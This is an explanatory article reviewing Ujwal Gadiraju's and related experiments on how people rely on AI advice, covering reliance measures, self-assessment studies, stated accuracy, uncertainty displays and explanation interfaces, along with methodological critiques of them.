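# Ujwal Gadiraju on appropriate reliance and trust calibration in human-AI decisions

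## Who is Ujwal Gadiraju, and how do these studies measure reliance on AI?

Ujwal Gadiraju is a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands who studies how people use AI advice when they make decisions. A radiologist, a loan officer or someone planning a trip may get a recommendation from an AI system and be free to ignore it. Both the system and the person are sometimes wrong, so the result depends on whether the person follows the right recommendations and rejects the wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Gadiraju and a changing group of students and colleagues run controlled online experiments to study what helps or hinders it.

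Gadiraju earned a master's degree at TU Delft in 2012 and a doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover in 2017, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the L3S Research Center in Hannover until 2020. TU Delft's staff page *Ujwal Gadiraju* lists Gadiraju as an associate professor in the Web Information Systems group and director of the university's Design@Scale AI lab. Much of the work on reliance appears in two doctoral theses that Gadiraju co-supervised. Sara Salimzadeh's *Living in the Age of AI* (2024) is about how the task and its setting shape decisions made with AI, and Gaole He's *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) is about how to promote appropriate reliance, including on AI agents that carry out plans.

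### From crowd work to AI advice

Before studying AI advice, Gadiraju worked mainly on crowdsourcing, which means splitting a job into small online tasks and paying many people a little for each. These crowd workers label pictures, transcribe recordings or answer surveys through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Because employers never meet the workers, they need other ways to check the quality of their work.

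One of Gadiraju's answers was to study how accurately workers judge their own performance. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an earlier study in which Gadiraju and colleagues gave crowd workers logical reasoning problems of varying difficulty. They found that poor performers tended to overrate their results, and proposed using self-assessments to select workers. The later experiments on AI advice also used logic problems and compared people's estimated scores with their real ones.

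Gadiraju and colleagues also studied unclear instructions, which workers often try to follow anyway because they need the income, and how some workers cut corners in online surveys. They compared crowdsourced studies with laboratory ones, noting that crowdsourcing gives researchers a larger and more varied pool of participants but less control over who takes part and under what conditions. In 2021 Tim Draws, Gadiraju and colleagues published a twelve-item checklist that helps designers of crowdsourcing tasks look for cognitive biases before collecting data. Its items include confirmation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

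The reliance experiments show these habits. *Knowing About Knowing* included three instructions among its questions, such as an order to select answer B, to catch participants who were not reading. It also locked the submit button for 30 seconds on every task. Its pilot study had ten participants, and the researchers judged the difficulty of the tasks from the six who passed all the attention checks.

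Gadiraju and Sihang Qiu also tested chat interfaces as a way to keep workers engaged in small paid tasks. Draws and Gadiraju studied how search results ranked in favour of one side affect people's attitudes on debated topics. Gadiraju and Agathe Balayn have studied how developers use toolkits for checking algorithmic fairness, as well as trust along the supply chain of large language models. With Garrett Allen and Gaole He, Gadiraju has considered what generative models could do in crowdsourcing workflows.

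### Reliance, trust and the meaning of "appropriate"

Reliance is a behaviour, and a person relies on an AI when their final decision follows its advice. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. The two don't always match. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still best. In their own experiment, 199 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI's help, and half of them also saw which words had counted most towards the AI's verdict. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, people in that half switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time, against 30% for the others. Yet average trust was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

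Trust calibration means matching a person's trust to the AI's actual reliability. A high trust score therefore can't be judged good or bad without knowing how well the system performs. For this reason, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticises much of the empirical work for measuring trust as a single overall self-report.

Appropriate reliance is harder to define. Gadiraju and colleagues define it as relying on the AI when it is accurate and not when it is inaccurate, but they add that "accurate" might better mean more accurate than the person. The difference matters when a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, an example Schemmer and colleagues take from earlier research on automation. If the machine's errors are random, the person can't spot them and does best by following every recommendation. The person can hope to pick out the bad advice only if the errors have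 some pattern. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, nonetheless hold that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying, not relying on it appropriately.

Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter test, counting reliance as appropriate only when a person working with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Their participants did not pass this test, with or without explanations, because the AI's advice did not significantly change their accuracy. Researchers can therefore mean quite different things by "appropriate reliance", and readers have to check what each of them measured.

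### The two-stage decision and its measures

Most of these experiments have people decide twice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, a participant first reads a short passage and answers a four-option question about it. In one passage, a physician argues that people in the physician's country suffer fewer ulcers, citing as evidence that doctors there prescribe less ulcer medicine. The participant must pick the statement that most strengthens the argument. The participant then sees the same task again, with the AI's choice beside their own, and can keep or change their answer.

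The studies record a person's first answer, before they see the AI's advice, because a final answer that matches correct advice isn't enough to tell whether the advice helped or the person already knew. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, and divide the rest into four outcomes. If the person starts wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct and keeping the first answer is under-reliance. If the person starts right and the advice is wrong, keeping the first answer is correct and switching is over-reliance.

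From these outcomes Schemmer and colleagues built two measures, which He and colleagues adopted under slightly longer names:

- RAIR (relative positive AI reliance) = switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right.
- RSR (relative positive self-reliance) = right answers kept against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong.

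He and colleagues also report two older measures that don't depend on who was right. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

In an example with ten yes-or-no tasks, the AI is right on seven and the person alone is right on six. The person's first answer differs from the AI's on five tasks. Since there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time, and the AI is right on three of these tasks and the person on two. They agree on the other five tasks and are right on four of them. After seeing the advice, the person switches to the AI's answer on two of the three disagreements where the AI is right, and on one of the two where it is wrong.

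RAIR is then 2/3 and RSR is 1/2. The person switched in three of the five disagreements, so the switch fraction is 3/5. They agreed with the AI from the start on the other five tasks, so eight of the ten final answers match the AI's, and the agreement fraction is 8/10. The person ends with 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 right answers, one more than they got alone and the same number the AI would have got alone. Perfect reliance would give nine, because the person and the AI began with the same wrong answer on the tenth task.

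The table compares this person with three others who start from the same first answers.

| Behaviour | RAIR | RSR | Switch fraction | Agreement fraction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 1 | 0/5 | 5/10 | 6/10 |
| Switches as in the example | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Always switches | 1 | 0 | 5/5 | 10/10 | 7/10 |
| Relies perfectly | 1 | 1 | 3/5 | 8/10 | 9/10 |

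The person in the example has the same switch and agreement fractions as the perfect one, despite getting seven answers right instead of nine. Accuracy also fails to distinguish the person in the example from someone who copies the AI every time, since both get seven right.

Telling all four people apart requires both RAIR and RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that pointed to features of the input, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Judged by RAIR alone, the examples would have looked like a success. It was unclear from the data whether they did more good than harm.

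In the hotel-review experiment, the group without explanations had an average RSR of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But this also means that when the AI contradicted them, people gave up a right answer 28% of the time, close to the 30% of the time they gave up a wrong one. People who seldom change their minds, whatever the advice, would produce similar rates. In the group with explanations, people gave up right answers 31% of the time and wrong answers 39% of the time. That looks more like telling good advice from bad, though the rise in RAIR from 30% to 39% only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance.

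A score that combines results for right and wrong advice can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. If an AI is usually right, people who follow it more often will score better overall even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

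The scores are also based on few decisions. He and his colleagues gave participants tasks in batches of six, with wrong advice on two, so one person's RSR for a batch depends on at most two decisions, and on fewer if the person's own first answer to either was wrong. With four answer options, the person and the AI can also disagree and both be wrong. Such cases count toward the switch fraction but not toward RAIR or RSR. Averaging over 249 participants reduces some of this noise, but one person's score is weak evidence of how well that person relies on AI.

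### Paid strangers, stand-in tasks and fixed advice

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, including several of Gadiraju's. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that the wider field largely neglects realistic decisions. A logic puzzle is a reasonable substitute in one respect, because lay people understand it and still find it hard enough to want help, but it cannot reproduce a nurse's training or responsibility for the patient.

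Payment is meant to make up for some of the responsibility that participants lack. In the pilot for *Knowing About Knowing*, participants earned £7.50 an hour plus £0.05 for each correct decision. The bonus equals 24 seconds' pay at that rate, while each question took about a minute to answer properly. Such a small sum probably doesn't make anyone feel as responsible as they would for a real medical or financial decision.

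Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed the incentives used in 97 papers on decisions that crowd workers made with AI. Base pay appeared in 83 of them and bonuses in 52. Researchers mostly set these amounts by rule of thumb and gave no reason. Only 12 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results. The few experiments that varied the rewards had mixed results. One found an effect on over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to trust within the small range it tried. Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers first decide which behaviour they want to encourage, then set base pay and bonus to suit, and publish their reasons. They have built a reporting template and a public repository to support this. This would make experiments easier to compare, though the bonuses could still be small.

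How participants are paid can also change how much they rely on AI, so a level of reliance measured under one payment scheme may not hold under another. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues ran a price-estimation experiment with almost 1,500 participants for *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*. They found that people on financial incentives relied more on an algorithm than people on fixed pay, whereas earlier studies had found that incentives undermined the use of algorithms.

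Gadiraju and colleagues fixed the AI's advice in advance so that it was right on four of every six tasks. Schemmer and colleagues used a working model that was 86% accurate, but selected the hotel reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Researchers do this because RSR is computed from cases where the AI is wrong, and a good AI makes few mistakes. As a result, participants meet errors at a rate the researcher chose. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, cite evidence that people soon over-rely on very reliable automation and under-rely on unreliable automation. If so, an experiment with an AI that is wrong a third of the time may find a lot of under-reliance that people would not show towards a better system.

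### Do the measures capture good decisions?

Schoeffer and colleagues also object to the two-stage procedure. In many real decisions, people see the recommendation from the start and make no unaided first attempt, and people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it. In their literature survey, He and colleagues describe an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which making people decide before seeing the advice was one of several methods that reduced over-reliance. The standard way of measuring reliance may therefore alter it, and two-stage experiments probably understate how readily people accept wrong advice in everyday use. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the procedure, because RAIR and RSR cannot be computed without a first answer.

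Leaving out cases of initial agreement also has a drawback. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites a finding that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. This could easily have happened on the one task in the worked example that the person and the AI both got wrong, but neither RAIR nor RSR includes that task. Definitions based only on the final answer count it as over-reliance, but they cannot distinguish a person whom the AI misled from one who was already wrong.

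Another dispute concerns the link between reliance and results. Under Schoeffer and colleagues' definitions, final accuracy equals the AI's accuracy plus the share of correct overrides minus the share of wrong ones. The person in the example overrode the AI once rightly and once wrongly, and so gained nothing over the AI. Someone who rejected both wrong recommendations and one correct one would get eight out of ten, beating the AI despite under-relying on it. Imperfect reliance can therefore still be worthwhile, which is why Schoeffer and colleagues want researchers to report reliance and decision quality separately.

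These measures assume that somebody knows the right answer. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that the field applies trust calibration far beyond the problems where that assumption holds. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An AI correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The usual measures would count this as appropriate reliance, because the advice was correct and the hiker followed it. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask somebody with more experience, and a measure of whether people accept or reject a recommendation doesn't account for those options.

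Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs a known right answer, a fixed benchmark and a fixed list of options. Outside the laboratory all three may be missing, and the AI may change what the user wants. They still consider calibration useful for well-defined problems. A multiple-choice logic question is very well defined, so their criticism doesn't invalidate Gadiraju's measurements, but it raises the question of how far the results generalise to medicine, law or personal advice.

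Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) make the opposite criticism in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. By Benk and Sokol's account, they find that many experiments leave the decision problem too vague to support rigorous claims about how people ought to have decided. They propose specifying the problem more tightly, with explicit payoffs and a best possible strategy to compare people with. Benk and Sokol reply that this would exclude the decisions of most interest. Both sides have a point, but an experimenter cannot satisfy both, because making the right answer checkable also makes the task less like the open-ended choices for which people increasingly consult AI.

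Gadiraju had conceded part of this before these critiques appeared. The abstract of a 2023 talk, *The How, What, and Why of Effective Human-AI Decision Making*, says that judging a single piece of AI advice is quite challenging, especially without feedback on the system's performance, and that accuracy on one dataset may be a poor guide to accuracy on another. Salimzadeh's thesis comes closer to Benk and Sokol's concern. It criticises research that concentrates on the individual and the AI but neglects the context of the decision, and it notes that AI systems may perform poorly when conditions are uncertain and change quickly. Salimzadeh responded by varying the task in controlled experiments, one of which compared trip-planning tasks with and without uncertainty about the future.

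## Do people misuse AI advice because they misjudge themselves or the system?

Someone who rejects good advice from an AI may think too highly of their own judgement or too little of the system's. Gadiraju, He and their colleagues have tested both explanations. In separate experiments they corrected people's view of their own performance, told them how accurate the AI was, and had them look for its mistakes. None of this reliably improved how people used the advice, and the results leave more doubt about the cause than the researchers' conclusions suggest.

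### People who overrate their scores

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic greatly overestimated how well they had done. They argued that people need the same skill to do a task well as to notice that they have done it badly. Gadiraju and colleagues suspected that this Dunning-Kruger effect also makes people stick to wrong answers when an AI offers better ones, and used logic questions in their experiment to test this.

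The 249 participants answered six questions, then four practice questions, then six more. Half the participants got a tutorial on the practice questions. It showed them the right answer and, if they had missed it, a handwritten explanation of why it was right and their own choice was wrong. The other half got no feedback. Half of each group also saw highlights on the five passages that had counted most towards the AI's choice, which made four conditions.

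After each set of six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. The researchers measured self-assessment by subtracting the true number from this estimate, so a positive result means the person overestimated. On the first set, 101 people overestimated.

| Self-assessment on the first six questions | Final accuracy | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
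| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged their score correctly. The overestimators also got far fewer questions right. Gadiraju and colleagues concluded that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance. However, people who underestimated their score did even better than those who judged it correctly.

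The researchers evaluated the tutorial on the 87 people who had received it after misjudging their first score. Their score estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after it, but the effect on their decisions was much less encouraging.

| | Underestimators, before | Underestimators, after | Overestimators, before | Overestimators, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
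| Final accuracy | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Switch fraction | 47% | 48% | 31% | 36% |
| RAIR | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| RSR | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

The overestimators' gains did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance, while the underestimators became significantly less accurate. Gadiraju and his colleagues suggest that the underestimators began to feel superior to the AI after learning that they were better than they had thought. Alternatively, seeing the AI make mistakes may have made them reluctant to rely on it.

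### Overconfidence or arithmetic?

The paper's tables are also consistent with a more mundane explanation, which no published critique seems to have raised. The self-assessment measure is calculated partly from a person's actual score. Suppose all 249 people had guessed, with no idea of their real result, that they got four questions right. Those who scored three or less would count as overestimators, and those who scored five or six as underestimators. The overestimators would have low accuracy by definition. They would probably also have switched less, because the AI was right on four of the six questions and people who took its advice tended to score higher. In that case, rejecting good advice would have made them overestimators, rather than overestimating themselves having led them to reject it.

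Gadiraju and colleagues checked for the Dunning-Kruger effect by comparing the top and bottom quarters of participants by score. In the bottom quarter, 46 of 63 people overestimated their score, compared with 7 of 63 in the top quarter. But people with higher scores have less room to overestimate, and someone who got all six answers right cannot overestimate at all.

The RSR column also fits the overconfidence theory poorly. People who trust their own judgement too much should hold on to their right answers as stubbornly as their wrong ones, yet the overestimators had the lowest RSR. Low scorers both keep wrong answers and give up right ones, so sorting people by score would produce this pattern. This is only weak evidence, since RSR is based on so few decisions.

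The before-and-after results may partly reflect regression to the mean. A score on six questions is partly luck, so on average, people picked out for a high score will do worse the next time and people picked out for a low score will do better, even if nobody teaches them anything. Both groups did move towards the overall average of 57%, and the gap between them shrank from 27 points to 4. The underestimators also switched to the AI's answers as often after the tutorial as before it, which is hard to explain if they had come to feel superior to the AI or had lost faith in it.

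The improvement in self-assessment is open to the same doubt. He and his colleagues excluded everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, and people selected for a wrong first guess will usually guess better the second time. They also report that, among overestimators, better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the improvement in accuracy. Here too, both measures are calculated from the score. If someone guesses four both times and their score rises from two to three, their self-assessment improves by one even though their guess hasn't changed.

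A fair test would compare underestimators and overestimators who got the tutorial with those who did not. The results section does not include this comparison, although the data are public. It compares all four conditions on the second set of questions, where neither the tutorial nor the highlights had a significant effect. Gadiraju and his colleagues think the tutorial's benefit to one group cancelled its harm to the other. They may be right, but a tutorial that had no effect on either group would have given the same result.

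Overconfidence may still matter, but showing that it does requires a measure of confidence that doesn't include the score. Gadiraju and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by James Schaffer and colleagues that used such a measure. Players who said they knew the task well also said they trusted an intelligent assistant more than other players did, but they relied on it less.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect among chatbot users

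Psychologists have a similar disagreement about the Dunning-Kruger effect itself. Gignac and Zajenkowski are among those who think it may be a statistical artefact, while Jansen and colleagues found the pattern again in a large sample in 2021. Because an artefact would replicate too, Jansen and colleagues also modelled how people judge their answers, and concluded that poor performers are less sensitive to evidence about how they are doing. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) offers a third explanation. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks, and the same task is harder for someone with less ability, so the effect may not require unskilled people to have any special difficulty judging themselves.

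Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, looked for the effect among people using ChatGPT. They gave 246 participants 20 logic questions from the US law-school admission test and required them to prompt ChatGPT at least once per question. Participants scored about three points higher than people in Jansen's study, who had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by four points. The usual difference between strong and weak performers disappeared. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged themselves less accurately. A second study of 452 people included a group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-assessment, and the results were the same.

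Most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, and they often pasted in the question and accepted the reply. These people overestimated their results while relying heavily on the AI, whereas the overestimators in the earlier experiment had resisted it. In both studies, people estimated scores they had achieved with AI help. Such an estimate can be too high because people overrate themselves or because they overrate the AI, and only overrating themselves gives them a reason to reject its advice.

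The overestimate may be smaller with newer models. Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and later models make fewer mistakes on such questions. Someone who copies nearly perfect answers has little room to overestimate their score.

### Does it help to state the AI's accuracy?

People might also reject good advice because they don't know or don't understand how accurate the AI is. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (2023), He, Buijsman and Gadiraju tested this by asking 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, each listing twelve details such as the applicant's income and credit history. In a pilot, 20 people working without AI got 43% right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

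The AI was right on seven of the ten applications. One group saw only its recommendations, while a second was also told that the AI was 75% accurate. A third group got the percentage and an analogy, which compared the AI's accuracy to the accuracy of five-day weather forecasts, the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

Stating the AI's accuracy made no significant difference to any measure of reliance. People got 54% of the loans right with the recommendation alone and 55% when they also saw the accuracy as a percentage. With an analogy they got 48%, which was significantly worse. Copying the AI every time would have given them 70%.

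Of the 102 people who saw an analogy, 57 commented on it unfavourably and 32 favourably. Fourteen critics said the percentage was already clear enough. Another 14 didn't know the thing it was compared to, including one who wrote, "I've never experienced the punctuality of a French train." People who were familiar with the comparison felt they understood the AI better, but they relied on it no differently. People's self-rated skill with numbers also made no significant difference.

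The researchers then ran a follow-up in which 248 people each saw all three analogies, and found no difference in reliance or accuracy between the analogies. Everyone saw analogies, so the follow-up could not show whether seeing one did any harm.

Gadiraju and his colleagues concluded that people had understood the percentage well enough and probably overrated their own skill at judging loans, but they did not measure this. They also describe the problem as under-reliance, but participants' mistakes were split almost evenly between rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice. The AI was wrong on only three loans in ten, so people's final answers matched about 80% of its wrong recommendations and only about 66% of its right ones. Overconfidence would make people reject good and bad advice alike, so it cannot explain this pattern by itself.

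A stated accuracy above 75% might have had more effect. Gadiraju and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Ming Yin and colleagues asked people to predict whether someone wanted a second date. When people weren't told the AI's accuracy, about 75% of their final decisions matched its predictions. Telling them it was 60% or 70% accurate made no difference, and telling them 90% or 95% raised agreement only to 80%. Halfway through, some participants saw how well they and the AI had done. After that, the stated accuracy no longer mattered, and they relied on the AI more because it had usually done better than they had. This is better evidence for the theory that people overrate themselves relative to the AI, though even these participants relied on it less than they should have.

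More detail about accuracy doesn't necessarily help. In 2022, Sangseok You and colleagues found that people became less inclined to use an algorithm's advice when they saw a series of performance figures instead of one average. The researchers attributed this to the extra mental effort.

An overall percentage also doesn't show which recommendations are wrong, so it can't help people reject only those.

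### Showing uncertainty answer by answer

A confidence score for each recommendation could do more, if the scores are lower for wrong recommendations. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that people switched more often to predictions with high confidence scores. But in a study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, such scores did not make people more accurate.

Chatbots complicate this further because one reply may contain several claims, some much less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer that a language model had written in advance. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could check them by searching the web or following links. One group saw no information about uncertainty, another saw a single number for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a number for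 each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, although they were meant as a warning. The single figure and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less elsewhere, as if the diagram made it unnecessary. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy.

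Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard. Another likely reason is that the uncertainty figures were poor. They came from the model, either from the probability it had assigned to each word or from its own estimate of its confidence. Models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately kept such cases for realism. In those cases, no way of displaying the figures could have warned people of the mistake.

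### Seeing the AI fail

People may also lose faith in an AI too quickly after seeing it make a mistake. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake, and called this algorithm aversion. They later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output even slightly. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in an experiment where algorithms influenced people more than human advisers did. The type of task may explain some of the difference, because people seem more willing to accept an algorithm's advice on questions they consider objective.

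He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, hoped that training people to look closely at an AI's mistakes would teach them when to trust it. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that highlighted the ten words most important to its verdict. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it. Participants were not told that the AI was right on eight of each ten.

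In the training, people "debugged" the AI on eight more reviews. They corrected highlights that seemed misleading and said whether the AI's verdict was right, then got immediate feedback. One group saw the AI's best work first, another saw its worst work first, and a third saw the reviews in random order. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

The training did not help. Across the three debugging groups, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, the switch fraction from 34% to 28% and RAIR from 38% to 30%. The decline was clearest among people who saw the AI's worst work first, whose switch fraction fell from 39% to 29% and RAIR from 43% to 29%. He and colleagues attribute this to a bad first impression and advise against starting such training with the system's weaknesses.

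The evidence for that advice is thin. Changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the three orders, or between the trained groups and the control group. People may just have been tired, since the session took 51 minutes on average and the researchers had planned for 30. Gadiraju and colleagues also point out that 14 people in the best-first group matched or beat the AI's accuracy after training without simply copying it, against 9 in each of the other two debugging groups, but 11 people in the control group did the same without training.

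The design may also have worked against the training. The AI was right only half the time during debugging, compared with 80% in the main tasks. The researchers chose the lower rate to encourage a critical attitude and to avoid revealing the AI's real accuracy. Participants who took that rate as typical would have learned to trust the AI too little.

The experiment gives some direct evidence on whether people misjudge themselves or the system, because it asked participants about both. On average, they thought the AI had got 5.8 of ten reviews right, when it had got eight. They estimated their own final scores at 6.6 on the first set and 6.4 on the second, and their true average was 6.4. Gadiraju and colleagues suggest that the Dunning-Kruger effect made participants too optimistic about their own results, but as a group they judged those results almost perfectly, and wrongly believed they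 had beaten the AI because they underrated it.

In the expanded version of the paper, He and colleagues report that people's confidence fell by 0.42 points on a five-point scale when the AI disagreed with them. People still kept their own answer in about seven out of ten disagreements.

Misjudging oneself and misjudging the AI may be hard to separate. Without feedback, people can judge an AI only by comparing its answers with their own, and Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin found in 2021 that they then rely on it more if it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer will count the AI's right answer as a mistake. The hotel-review results fit this account, since the worst quarter of participants thought the AI had got 4.7 of ten right, while the best quarter thought 6.9. But the best quarter may instead have scored higher because they thought well of the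 AI, which gave them more reason to follow it, and following it raised scores.

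## Do explanations, chat interfaces and visible plans help people rely on AI appropriately?

People who see only an AI's advice have little to judge it by except their own opinion. An explanation might help by giving the reasons for the advice, so that people can accept it when it is well founded and reject it when it isn't. Gadiraju's group has tried everyday analogies, a chat assistant that answers questions, and step-by-step plans that people can check and edit. Several of these aids changed how often people followed the AI, but there is much less evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

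### Explaining medical features with analogies

Lay people often can't interpret explanations that only highlight parts of the input, such as pixels in a photograph. Concept-level explanations instead name features that a human expert would recognise. An AI that finds prostate cancer in a tissue sample might cite "cribriform and fused glands". A pathologist can check whether the glands are there, but a patient doesn't know what they look like or why they matter.

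In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap with analogies. Their example compares diagnosing prostate cancer from those glands to recognising a unicorn by its horn. The comparison conveys how strong the evidence is but doesn't help anyone see whether the glands are in the sample.

The researchers collected 600 analogies by asking 100 crowd workers to write six each. Each analogy had to explain why an AI had classified a meal as high or low in calories, or a photograph as showing a particular room. One worker wrote that a fireplace is seldom found in a bedroom, just as dogs are seldom found in a fish tank.

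Five experts with at least basic knowledge of machine learning rated 294 of the analogies and judged about a third to be factually wrong. They found the others simple (4.1 out of 5) but only moderately helpful (3.2), and they often disagreed. For example, one worker compared the rarity of lemon in high-calorie food to hair being irrelevant for recognising a human, and the experts scored the analogy's helpfulness 1, 5, 5, 1 and 2.

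The researchers published this part in 2022 and later added a test of whether analogies improve decisions. In the test, 280 people judged whether 14 skin lesions were malignant or benign, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about ten of them. To avoid giving away the answer, the researchers replaced words such as "irregular" in the medical terms with "type 1" or "type 2".

One group saw only the AI's verdict. A second also saw a list of features, such as "absence of Streaks - type 1: strong evidence". A third got a plain statement that these streaks are definitely a sign of malignancy, so their absence suggests a benign lesion. A fourth got the same statement with an analogy, such as that a beak is a definite sign of a bird. The fifth had to click to see the analogy.

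| Shown with the AI's verdict | Final accuracy | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 55% | 53% | 32% |
| List of features | 64% | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Plain statement | 65% | 67% | 70% | 35% |
| Plain statement and analogy | 62% | 55% | 54% | 39% |
| Plain statement, analogy on request | 63% | 58% | 58% | 43% |

The plain statement made people significantly more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, but adding an analogy removed most of that gain. Gadiraju and his colleagues conclude that the plain statement reduced under-reliance but may also have caused over-reliance, because this group's RSR was low. However, people who saw no explanation had an even lower RSR, and the differences in RSR were not statistically significant, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of benefit. The benefit was also limited, since overall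 accuracy hardly changed and every group was less accurate than the AI, which was right 71% of the time.

Across all groups, correct advice raised accuracy from 56% to 80% on ten lesions, while wrong advice lowered it from 40% to 22% on the other four. The explanations probably gave people too little to check. People could open a chart with a sample picture of each feature, but a novice will struggle to match a new lesion to a single example. If the AI has misidentified a feature in the image, a comparison with beaks and birds won't reveal the error.

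Of the participants who had access to analogies, 39% found them helpful. One complained that they amounted to "saying water is wet". Participants who found them helpful trusted the AI more, but their reliance on it did not differ significantly.

### Asking the AI why

A fixed explanation may not answer the question a person has in mind. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, therefore built a chat assistant that explains an AI's advice on request. The 306 participants judged ten loan applications, and the AI was right on seven. One group saw only its recommendations, while the others could also ask five kinds of question:

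- How does a particular feature, such as income, affect creditworthiness in general?
- Which features mattered most for this applicant?
- What is the smallest change to the application that would reverse the AI's recommendation?
- What would the AI recommend if the applicant's details were different?
- Which sequence of steps led to the recommendation?

One group found the answers under five tabs on a dashboard. Another chose questions from buttons and menus in a chat window. A third used a similar chat window that also steered them back to the three features they had considered most important when deciding alone. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, which chose a suitable explanation and put it into words.

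| Source of explanations | Final accuracy | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 31% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 57% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 58% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat that steers | 64% | 57% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 63% | 57% | 48% | 11% |

All four kinds of explanation led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Only the chat with buttons significantly raised RAIR, while all four significantly lowered RSR. People using the GPT-4 assistant gave up a right answer 89% of the time when the AI contradicted it, compared with 43% for people without explanations. Each person got wrong advice on only three loans, but RSR fell sharply in every explanation group. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of them.

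People who used the dashboard or either of the simpler chatbots rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but they did not make significantly better decisions. The GPT-4 group's judgments of which features mattered most matched the AI's own ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. The GPT-4 group also took the longest, at 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for the group without explanations.

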